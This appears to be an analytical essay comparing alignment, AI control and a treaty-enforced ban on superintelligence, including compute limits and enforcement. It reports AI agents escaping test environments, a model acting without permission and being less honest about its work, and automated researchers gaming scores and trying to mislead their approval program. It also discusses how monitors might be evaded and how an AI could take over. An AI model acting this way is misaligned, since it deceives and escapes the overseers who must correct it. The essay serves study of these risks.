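AI companies say they learn how to align models by building and using them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for releasing gradually stronger systems, so that society can adapt to each one and developers are less likely to face a single chance to get AGI right. It also says that stopping AGI forever is neither possible nor desirable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of learning this way. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its tests had not caught. It suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and its own monitoring, and restored limited access.

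This approach depends on early failures being mild enough to learn from. AI agents left their test environments several times in 2026. When Anthropic investigated the incidents involving its own models, it found that biased reasoning had become less common in its released models over time, which it tentatively credits to better training. But its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the misalignment was.

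Newer models are not always better aligned. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Optimists can reply that OpenAI found these faults before release.

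Some people also argue that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it should be a careful company. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company finishes first and 60% if a reckless one does. Adding a careful company with an even chance of finishing first would cut the overall risk from 60% to 40%. But its entry might make everyone hurry. If that raised the two figures to 40% and 80%, the overall risk would be 60%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out.

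A careful company also needs a big enough lead to have time to be careful. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI says that a plan for American companies to race ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a reply to an essay arguing that the United States should stay ahead, says the alignment field is not ready and recommends an indefinite global halt.

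### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A couple of months might be enough if AI systems did most of the research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether models could help align their successors. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a test of this idea on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, obeying disguised harmful requests, seeking power, and exploiting loopholes in a task.

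For each failure, five research agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct the behaviour of a small open model. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then saw its score and the other agents' results before trying again, and could continue for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

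Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark:

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% would close half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Methods were disqualified if they made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

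The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The humans submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

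Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The humans could not see their results and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, so some of the best score is luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about three points, the luckiest would look about eight points better than it was. That is too little to explain the 65-point gap, but the humans' lack of a second attempt might explain much of it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result could have tried to fix the method.

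When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from, the agents did no better than those that chose their own direction. This suggests that people may soon contribute more by deciding what to measure than by proposing methods. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since all the agents had read the same human literature. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

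The experiment closest to the companies' long-term plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a training method that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was training, and the gap between people and a superintelligence would be far larger.

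### From known failures to superintelligence

The agents needed a score to optimise, and researchers can write a benchmark only for a failure they have noticed. Chen and colleagues warn that failures too minor to measure in today's models could become dangerous in stronger ones. Other failures might appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, in which case an agent could not test hundreds of remedies in a weekend. The small models also had no chance of taking over anything, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system capable of doing so would behave.

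Chen and colleagues found that some of the automated researchers cheated too, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But the 39 are only the cases that the monitor caught, and a more capable automated researcher might hide its cheating better.

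Geoffrey Irving thinks that the companies' plans could work, but he and three other researchers have also explained how automating alignment research might mislead the companies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI doing the research might sabotage it, or that people and AI together might find no solution. It focuses on the case where there is no sabotage and the research looks convincing, but it contains errors that neither people nor AI notice. Much alignment research has no clear measure of success, so a researcher may have to judge, for example, whether a result from a weak model carries over to a strong one. If people make systematic errors in such judgements, more research will not correct them, and developers will be confident in a system that is not aligned.

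Errors like these could accumulate if each generation of AI aligns the next. Suppose that each handover has a 5% chance of a serious, undetected error, and that the errors are independent. The chance that ten handovers all go well is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so the process fails 40% of the time although each step is 95% reliable. Real errors would probably not be independent. One mistaken idea might pass from generation to generation, which would make the total risk lower than 40% but would also make it unlikely that a later generation caught the mistake. The August study doesn't settle the Summit attendees' disagreement about having AI do alignment research, because it covers only the part of that research that is easy to score.

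### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first attempt

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes the best-known case against relying on current methods. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Training rewards behaviour but does not install a chosen goal, so a system may do well in training while acquiring some other goal.
2. A far more capable system will have options that never came up in training, and it will choose among them according to the goal it really has.
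3. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve if people cannot interfere.
4. Tests on systems too weak to take over cannot show what a system would do once it could. A system that recognises a test also has a reason to behave well.
5. If the first system able to take over has the wrong goal, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.
6. Engineers seldom get something this complicated right at the first attempt, and alignment researchers lack the mature theory that would give them a good chance.

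Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every country should stop working toward superintelligence. They illustrate the first two steps of their argument with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants used their intelligence to invent sweeteners with no calories. People acquired tastes that had once helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than a desire to reproduce as much as possible, and then found new ways to satisfy those tastes.

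Few alignment researchers claim that training can give an AI exactly the goal its developers intend. They disagree more about how far the resulting goal will be from the intended one. The August study gives optimists some support, because training against a few benchmarks also improved behaviour on tests that the agents had not seen, and on larger models. But a model 4.7 times the size of a very small one is still small, so the result doesn't show what will happen when a system first has the power to take over.

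Optimists also dispute that there will be a single, decisive first attempt. If capabilities increase gradually, each system will be only a little stronger than one developers have already studied, so the gap between testing and real use will stay small. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept gradual progress and still say that some system will be the first able to win a conflict with humanity, and that developers will not have tested one that capable before. The optimists' best answer is that aligned AI systems of nearly equal strength would help people check the new one. This depends on how well those helpers are aligned, which is what Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

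### Leahy on why a ban has to come first

Connor Leahy, who works with ControlAI, published a different argument in April 2026. In *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, he supposes for the sake of argument that somebody has a research plan that would produce a controllable superintelligence if carried out.

1. Nobody can build a controllable superintelligence without learning a great deal about how to build intelligence.
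2. An uncontrolled superintelligence needs the same sort of knowledge and is vastly easier to build.
3. Researchers will therefore know how to build the uncontrolled kind first.
4. Somebody will then build it, whether by accident or because a colleague leaves or an outsider reads the published papers.
5. Only absolute secrecy and control, a technical route with no overlap, or an enforced global ban could prevent this.
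6. No existing project has that degree of secrecy or such a separate route.

Leahy concludes that a global ban with powerful enforcement must be in place before anyone considers a project to build safe superintelligence. A competitor who skipped safety would finish sooner, even if the careful project had a perfect plan. This was also one of Miotti's reasons for wanting a prohibition.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, Leahy's would still hold if he were wrong about how hard alignment is. An alignment researcher who was sure that the problem had a solution could still accept his conclusion and want a ban to gain time to use that solution. This makes his argument a more promising basis for agreement, but it also leads directly to the monopoly that Ball feared. In a footnote, Leahy connects his reasoning with MAGIC, a proposal for a single international consortium with the exclusive right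 to do the most advanced AI research.

Readers who replied to Leahy mostly attacked two of his premises. One reader denied that unsafe superintelligence is easier to build than safe superintelligence. Anyone who builds an AI system wants it to do something, this reader argued, so they have to solve much of the safety problem along the way. GPT-3.5 was far more useful than GPT-3 because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback to do what people asked. The argument fits chatbots, because a chatbot that ignores its users is a worse product. But it does not show that a useful system will also be safe once it is capable enough to please its developers while pursuing another goal.

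A researcher at a leading AI company disputed that one unsafe superintelligence would be fatal, arguing that the world could survive it as long as safe systems had the vast majority of the computing power and used some of it to strengthen society's defences. If that is right, it would undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the first failure is final. Other readers answered that an attacker may need far fewer resources than a defender, since a small system that helped somebody obtain and release smallpox could do enormous damage. They added that the unsafe system might be the leading company's own, running on its servers with plenty of computing power. The researcher replied that the company monitors the risks of using models internally and works with outside reviewers, but declined to debate an outside expert who did not know the company's internal arrangements.

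Leahy's critics are right that his fourth step is not certain. A large lead in computing power might give the builders of a safe system enough time, but they would also need to know that their system was safe and to defend against attacks nobody had seen before. Another reader said the purpose of a ban was to give researchers time to write the textbook on safe superintelligence, until the safe kind was about as easy to build as the unsafe kind. On this view, faster alignment research could shorten the ban.

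### What control can and can't do

Control is meant for cases where alignment has failed. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and their colleagues, who introduced this line of research in 2023, therefore test safeguards by assuming that the model is hostile. One team designs the monitoring, and another plays the part of a model trying to get past it.

Such safeguards can be useful even if they are unreliable. Suppose that a monitor notices only one harmful step in five. A system that needed 20 separate steps to do serious damage would complete them all unnoticed with a probability of

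0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%, assuming that the monitor's chances are independent. After the first alarm, developers could shut the system down and study it. AI near human level would probably need many steps, so control could let developers get useful work from it. A superintelligence might need only one step, which the same monitor would miss 80% of the time. It might also work out what the monitor looks for.

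For this reason, many who work on control present it as a plan for the first dangerous systems and do not claim it would work on a superintelligence. Companies treat it as one protection among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment, and that the July incident at Hugging Face showed why nobody should rely on containment alone. OpenAI therefore combines both with monitoring, so that if one protection fails, another may work. But the protections could all fail for the same reason if a system became too clever for the people who designed them. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has already warned that developers may learn less from a model's written reasoning as models do more of their computation without writing it out.

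Control is therefore an alternative to a ban only for a limited period. Someone could support control for AI near human level and still want a ban on anything much stronger. The two strategies conflict if developers use the controlled systems to build a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment.

### The containment theorem

Some researchers have claimed that containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) base their proof on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this correctly for every program and input.

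No program can correctly report, for every program and input, whether running that program would harm people. If such a harm checker existed, it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. For any program T and input I, someone could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would harm people if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops.

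Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including harmful ones, and conclude that nobody could contain it. The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works for every possible program. Developers would need to check just one program, which they could design to be checkable. Similarly, no general method can determine whether every program stops, but anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and then quits will stop. Developers could also use an overcautious checker that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by definition, since they count a system as contained only if every harmless action is allowed.

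Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw part of this reply. They think that the methods engineers use to prove programs correct, for instance in train scheduling, suit only highly restricted programs. A superintelligence would have the state of the whole world as its input, and it could not help with epidemics or poverty if developers restricted it that much. Their view is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

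Their own example, the busy beaver problem, shows that a question with no general method of solution can still be answered in particular cases. The problem asks how much a very simple machine can write before it stops, and no program can solve it for machines of every size. In 2016 mathematicians had still not settled the case of machines with five internal states, because about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever and nobody could prove it. An online collaboration settled the case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. But the five-state case took decades, and a modern AI system has billions of weights.

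The theorem is therefore a poor argument for a ban, because it applies just as well to ordinary software, which people use every day without a proof that it is harmless. The practical difficulty of checking AI systems is a better argument. Developers do not design today's systems to be easy to check, and nobody has a precise definition of "harms people" to check them against.

### What evidence could show that a superintelligence is safe?

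Companies have started to accept that they should have to make a positive case for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write safety cases in other industries where failures can kill people. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, one plan included an "affirmative case" that the developer had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

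On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Several senior managers would review this documentation, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This review would come earlier than the pre-launch check Tegmark suggested. But the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* notes, and the reviewers would be the company's own managers. Mowshowitz thought full adoption would be a great improvement but did not know whether it would be enough.

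OpenAI described safety cases as a goal, and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Superintelligence would make this harder. In a safety case, a developer can argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Nobody could say that a superintelligence was too weak, and few people who work on control would promise that safeguards could stop it. So the developer would have to show that the system would not try, which means showing that alignment had worked.

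Testing alone could not show this. If a system has a probability *p* of doing something catastrophic in any one task, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests without incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million consecutive tests without a failure. Even that many would be enough only if the tests resembled real life and the system could not tell the difference.

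The developer would therefore need other evidence. Researchers might learn to read a system's goals from its weights, and confirm the method on models they had deliberately given hidden goals. They might also develop a theory of how goals change as systems become more capable, and check its predictions against the behaviour of several new generations. Outside experts would have to be able to examine the evidence and try to refute it. None of this would be proof, but it would give scientists a better basis for agreement than a good record in tests.

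### What supporters of all three could accept

OpenAI moved some way towards its critics on 30 November 2026, when it published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman concede that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

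This is not a ban, because OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI and expects the limits to move. Supporters of a ban don't necessarily want to stop all other AI development either. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, oppose a ban on new data centres and want to prohibit superintelligence specifically. Supporters of alignment, control and a ban could all accept a rule that nobody may train a system beyond an agreed level until independent experts have examined the evidence that it is safe. The rule would protect supporters of alignment from careless competitors. It would give supporters of control more time with systems that their methods might still contain, and supporters of a ban would get a prohibition for as long as the evidence was missing.

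They would then have to agree on the level and on who enforces it. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits these scores are hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI's proposal leaves enforcement undecided, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Scher and colleagues would bind states to the rule by treaty and set the limit well below superintelligence, because nobody knows where the danger begins. If the evidence never came, the rule would amount to a permanent ban. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but supporters of a ban want that commitment to be law.

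## A draft treaty that enforces a ban by restricting computing power and research

To ban training AI beyond an agreed level, governments must choose the level and decide who enforces it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed answers to both questions in a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that agree not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone else from building it. Scher and colleagues kept the same limits in a shorter version published in conference proceedings in 2026. They describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators should revise after further study.

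### Why the treaty limits computing power

In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not use this definition to judge a training run, because nobody can reliably predict beforehand what the system will be able to do, and afterwards it might be too late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they settle for limiting the amount of computation, which inspectors can measure.

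Under the draft treaty, governments must presume that a developer that exceeds this limit without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained a translation program above the limit without an exemption would therefore break the ban, whatever its intentions. This avoids Ball's objection that no statute could define superintelligence, because a court would need to know only how many operations the company had used. But someone still has to set the limit, and nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

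The treaty counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, using only techniques on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

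These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. People could keep using them, because companies have published the weights of many such models and cannot take them back, but nobody could train them much further. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. The coalition's technical body could exempt projects above the maximum that it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

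ControlAI, the campaign group led by Miotti, starts from abilities rather than computing power. Its *What is AI Extinction Risk?* calls for prohibiting superintelligence and restricting "the key capabilities" that make it possible. Such a law might, for example, forbid any system that can carry out AI research without human help. This has two advantages over a limit on computation. It would allow a very large model that could only forecast the weather, and it would still apply if somebody built a system with the forbidden ability using very little computation.

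The disadvantage is that regulators have to test for the ability, and a test can find it only once a system has it. A system that recognised the test might also hide what it could do. Regulators could test at intervals and stop training at the first warning signs, but that works only if the ability develops gradually enough to catch.

The two approaches would probably overlap. Miotti has described how states could watch for violations by tracking chips and data centres, so a ban on abilities may need limits on computation too. Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body would test models from the monitored range, pause any training run that showed worrying abilities, and tighten the limits if small models became too capable. An expert who supports one approach could therefore accept much of the other.

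### Finding the chips and checking their use

The limits mean little unless inspectors know where the chips are. The treaty's unit of computing power is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any cluster with more power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency, each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second that count towards training, so 16 of them would reach the maximum after

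10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about a week. Small clusters can therefore stay in private hands without much danger. But on the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could break the limit in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously.

Countries would have 120 days to find their clusters, declare them and bring them under monitoring. Large data centres could keep their present sites and owners, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 chips is therefore too low to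 enforce with satellite or power readings alone. Police and inspectors would also need sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. Member countries would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

New chips would be easier to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The coalition would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared building. It would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give them a reason to join. China's own chip industry is a partial exception to this concentration, but its factories would also be inspected if China joined.

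Inspectors would then have to check that the chips are running existing models, not training new ones. They could measure power use, install cameras, and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so chips joined by slow cables can run models for users but are of little use for training. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a building were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

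It is much harder to check that a finished model isn't doing something dangerous, such as research that leads to superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could contribute much to such research. That judgement looked outdated a year later, when Anthropic's research agents were beating human researchers at alignment tasks with a measurable score. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Someone who accepted the treaty as written in 2025 might reject the version needed by the time governments signed it.

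### Better algorithms and the case for restricting research

A fixed limit on computation also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the legal maximum would be worth

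3⁴ = 81

times as much as it was at the start. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would be worth 6⁴ = 1,296 times as much.

| After four years | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a run at the 10²⁴ limit, compared with the start | 81 times | 1,296 times |
| Limit that would keep ability at its original level | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Time 16 H100s would need to match a 10²⁴ run from the start | 9 days | 14 hours |

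At the lower rate, the technical body would have to cut the maximum almost to the level at which monitoring originally began. It would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to a fifth of a chip. Inspectors would soon be checking home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

Real progress is less regular than this. The transformer architecture behind today's language models alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery could undermine the treaty with little warning. Researchers might also find a very different approach that needs far less computing power.

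Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must restrict research too, although they admit that this is normally a bad idea. The treaty would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered computers, and better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not also advance general abilities.

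To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing.

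The restrictions would not have to stop progress. If they slowed it from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, the value of a training run at the computing limit would about double over four years and grow about 38-fold over twenty. Without the restrictions, it would grow about 3.5 billion-fold over twenty years. Limits on computing power alone could therefore be enough for a one-year pause, but not for a ban lasting decades. Experts may disagree about restricting research because they disagree about how long AI development has to stop.

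They may also disagree about what governments should be allowed to control. Ball prefers to regulate physical chokepoints, and someone with his outlook might accept inspectors in data centres but not a list of forbidden ideas. Such a list has a precedent in US law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

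Governments did most nuclear weapons research, whereas AI research is an open field in which thousands of people have built careers on publishing. In December 2024, only about a third of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts wanted slower progress. Some of that third might still refuse to let an official decide what they may publish.

The treaty's limits on research could restrict alignment researchers, who most need the extra time a ban would provide. A new training method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions better may also make it more useful, as human feedback did for GPT-3.5. If such a method made general-purpose AI much more capable, the technical body could control or prohibit work on it, however small the training run. Researchers could ask the body to redraw the boundary of restricted research, but they would still depend on its judgement. An alignment researcher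 might therefore support the ban but oppose its limits on research.

### Violations, withdrawal and the end of the treaty

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an explanation, which the other would have to provide within five days. It could also request an inspection at short notice. The treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, both countries would also run their own intelligence operations and receive all the technical body's data. But intelligence can only give grounds for suspicion about what happens inside a closed building, and the inspection that could confirm it might be blocked.

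The next steps would be sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act alone by sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the attack to what was necessary, and stop once the threat had gone. The other members would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. These measures would also apply to countries that had never signed.

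Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, including the Stuxnet computer worm and the air strikes of June 2025. Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could, so a strike by either on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous, whatever the two governments had promised each other. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of attack has to be explicit to deter anyone, and that writing it down allows the treaty to limit it. Miotti's proposal relies on export controls and sanctions, so people who agree on prohibiting superintelligence may still disagree on how far to go to enforce the ban.

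A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its machines for making advanced chips. It could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

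The treaty has no expiry date. Its articles set no conditions for lifting the ban, but Scher and colleagues suggest some separately. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to develop the technology carefully. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. The list resembles the first condition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement but leaves out the second, strong public support. The monitored project also raises Ball's worry about a monopoly. Because the council can change the treaty only unanimously, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place even if most scientists wanted to lift it.

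### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. People could keep using current models, and companies could develop specialised ones, but general-purpose AI would largely stop improving. Bostrom stresses that such a delay would harm patients whom a more capable system could have cured. Industry and financial markets would also lose money.

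The United States would also give up its lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues estimate at only about six months over the nearest Chinese company. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could see even this short lead as decisive, and would be reluctant to give China an equal veto over all further progress.

Inspections could leak secrets, because a developer would have to show inspectors, some of them from a rival country, all its training code and data before any run in the monitored range. Military and intelligence agencies also have chip clusters above the limit. The treaty would allow gentler inspections at sensitive sites, but this would make those sites the obvious places to cheat, and Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find it unfair.

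Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse the systems that enforce the treaty, which would concentrate computing power in fewer buildings and have officials keep lists of researchers and monitor their jobs. They answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of an aligned superintelligence. This reply is most persuasive to people who think alignment will probably succeed. People who expect alignment to fail have a stronger reason to accept the risk of abuse, because they expect the alternative to be extinction. The reply is least persuasive to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming at all, because they would see new surveillance powers with no benefit to offset them.

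Scher and colleagues could have reduced the chance of cheating by destroying the chips. A country breaking the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild its industry, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, even though a country that broke away could start training at once.

### How MIRI rates the alternatives

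*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), published six months before the treaty, compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "off switch" and later use it to halt the most advanced AI development. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. In the third, private companies keep developing AI with little regulation, as they do now. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

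| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent dictatorship. The halt gets the lowest or joint-lowest rating in every column. However, the ratings come from two researchers who favour a halt, and they describe how dangerous each scenario would be if it came about. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of reaching a halt separately, as a disadvantage. A government choosing what to attempt would need to consider both, because if an attempt to negotiate a halt had a one-in-ten chance of success and otherwise left the world with light regulation, most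 of the risk would remain.

The low rating for war is the most questionable, because the treaty that Scher and his colleagues later wrote relies, as a last resort, on the same threat of sabotage that earns the fourth scenario a high rating. An agreement could make the threat less dangerous, because inspectors would reduce false alarms and countries would know in advance what might provoke an attack. But this would help only if the inspections worked, and the two most powerful members could block them.

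The table also has no row for a slowdown or for strict licensing by national governments, so although it supports a halt over a race or the status quo, it cannot show that a halt is better than every alternative with serious support. More people could accept Barnett and Scher's case for building the off switch, because it doesn't depend on fear of misaligned AI. Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could work up to the treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and information sharing between the United States and China.

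### Whether policy specialists expect cooperation

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how they expected AI to be governed in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented. Only 5% thought national institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology.

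The experts considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement, and MIRI's treaty would also begin with one. They did not necessarily think a deal was likely, and Brandt and Segal call it a dim prospect. The experts were predicting what governments will do, so some of the 80% may still want a treaty very much. But pessimism can weaken support for a treaty, because an expert who would accept a ban that every country joined may prefer another policy if no country seems likely to join.

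More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, there is a case for drafting a treaty now, so that governments have a text ready when an accident happens. But waiting for an accident would make the treaty harder to enforce, because there would be more chips to find and more capable models already in use.

The survey found that experts were more sharply divided over how many actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, which matters just as much to the treaty. About 46% expected only a few, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. MIRI's inspections depend on advanced AI needing thousands of scarce chips. If the 54% are right, inspectors would have to monitor far more places. The treaty's supporters could reply that this is why they want to limit research and chip sales before the technology spreads.

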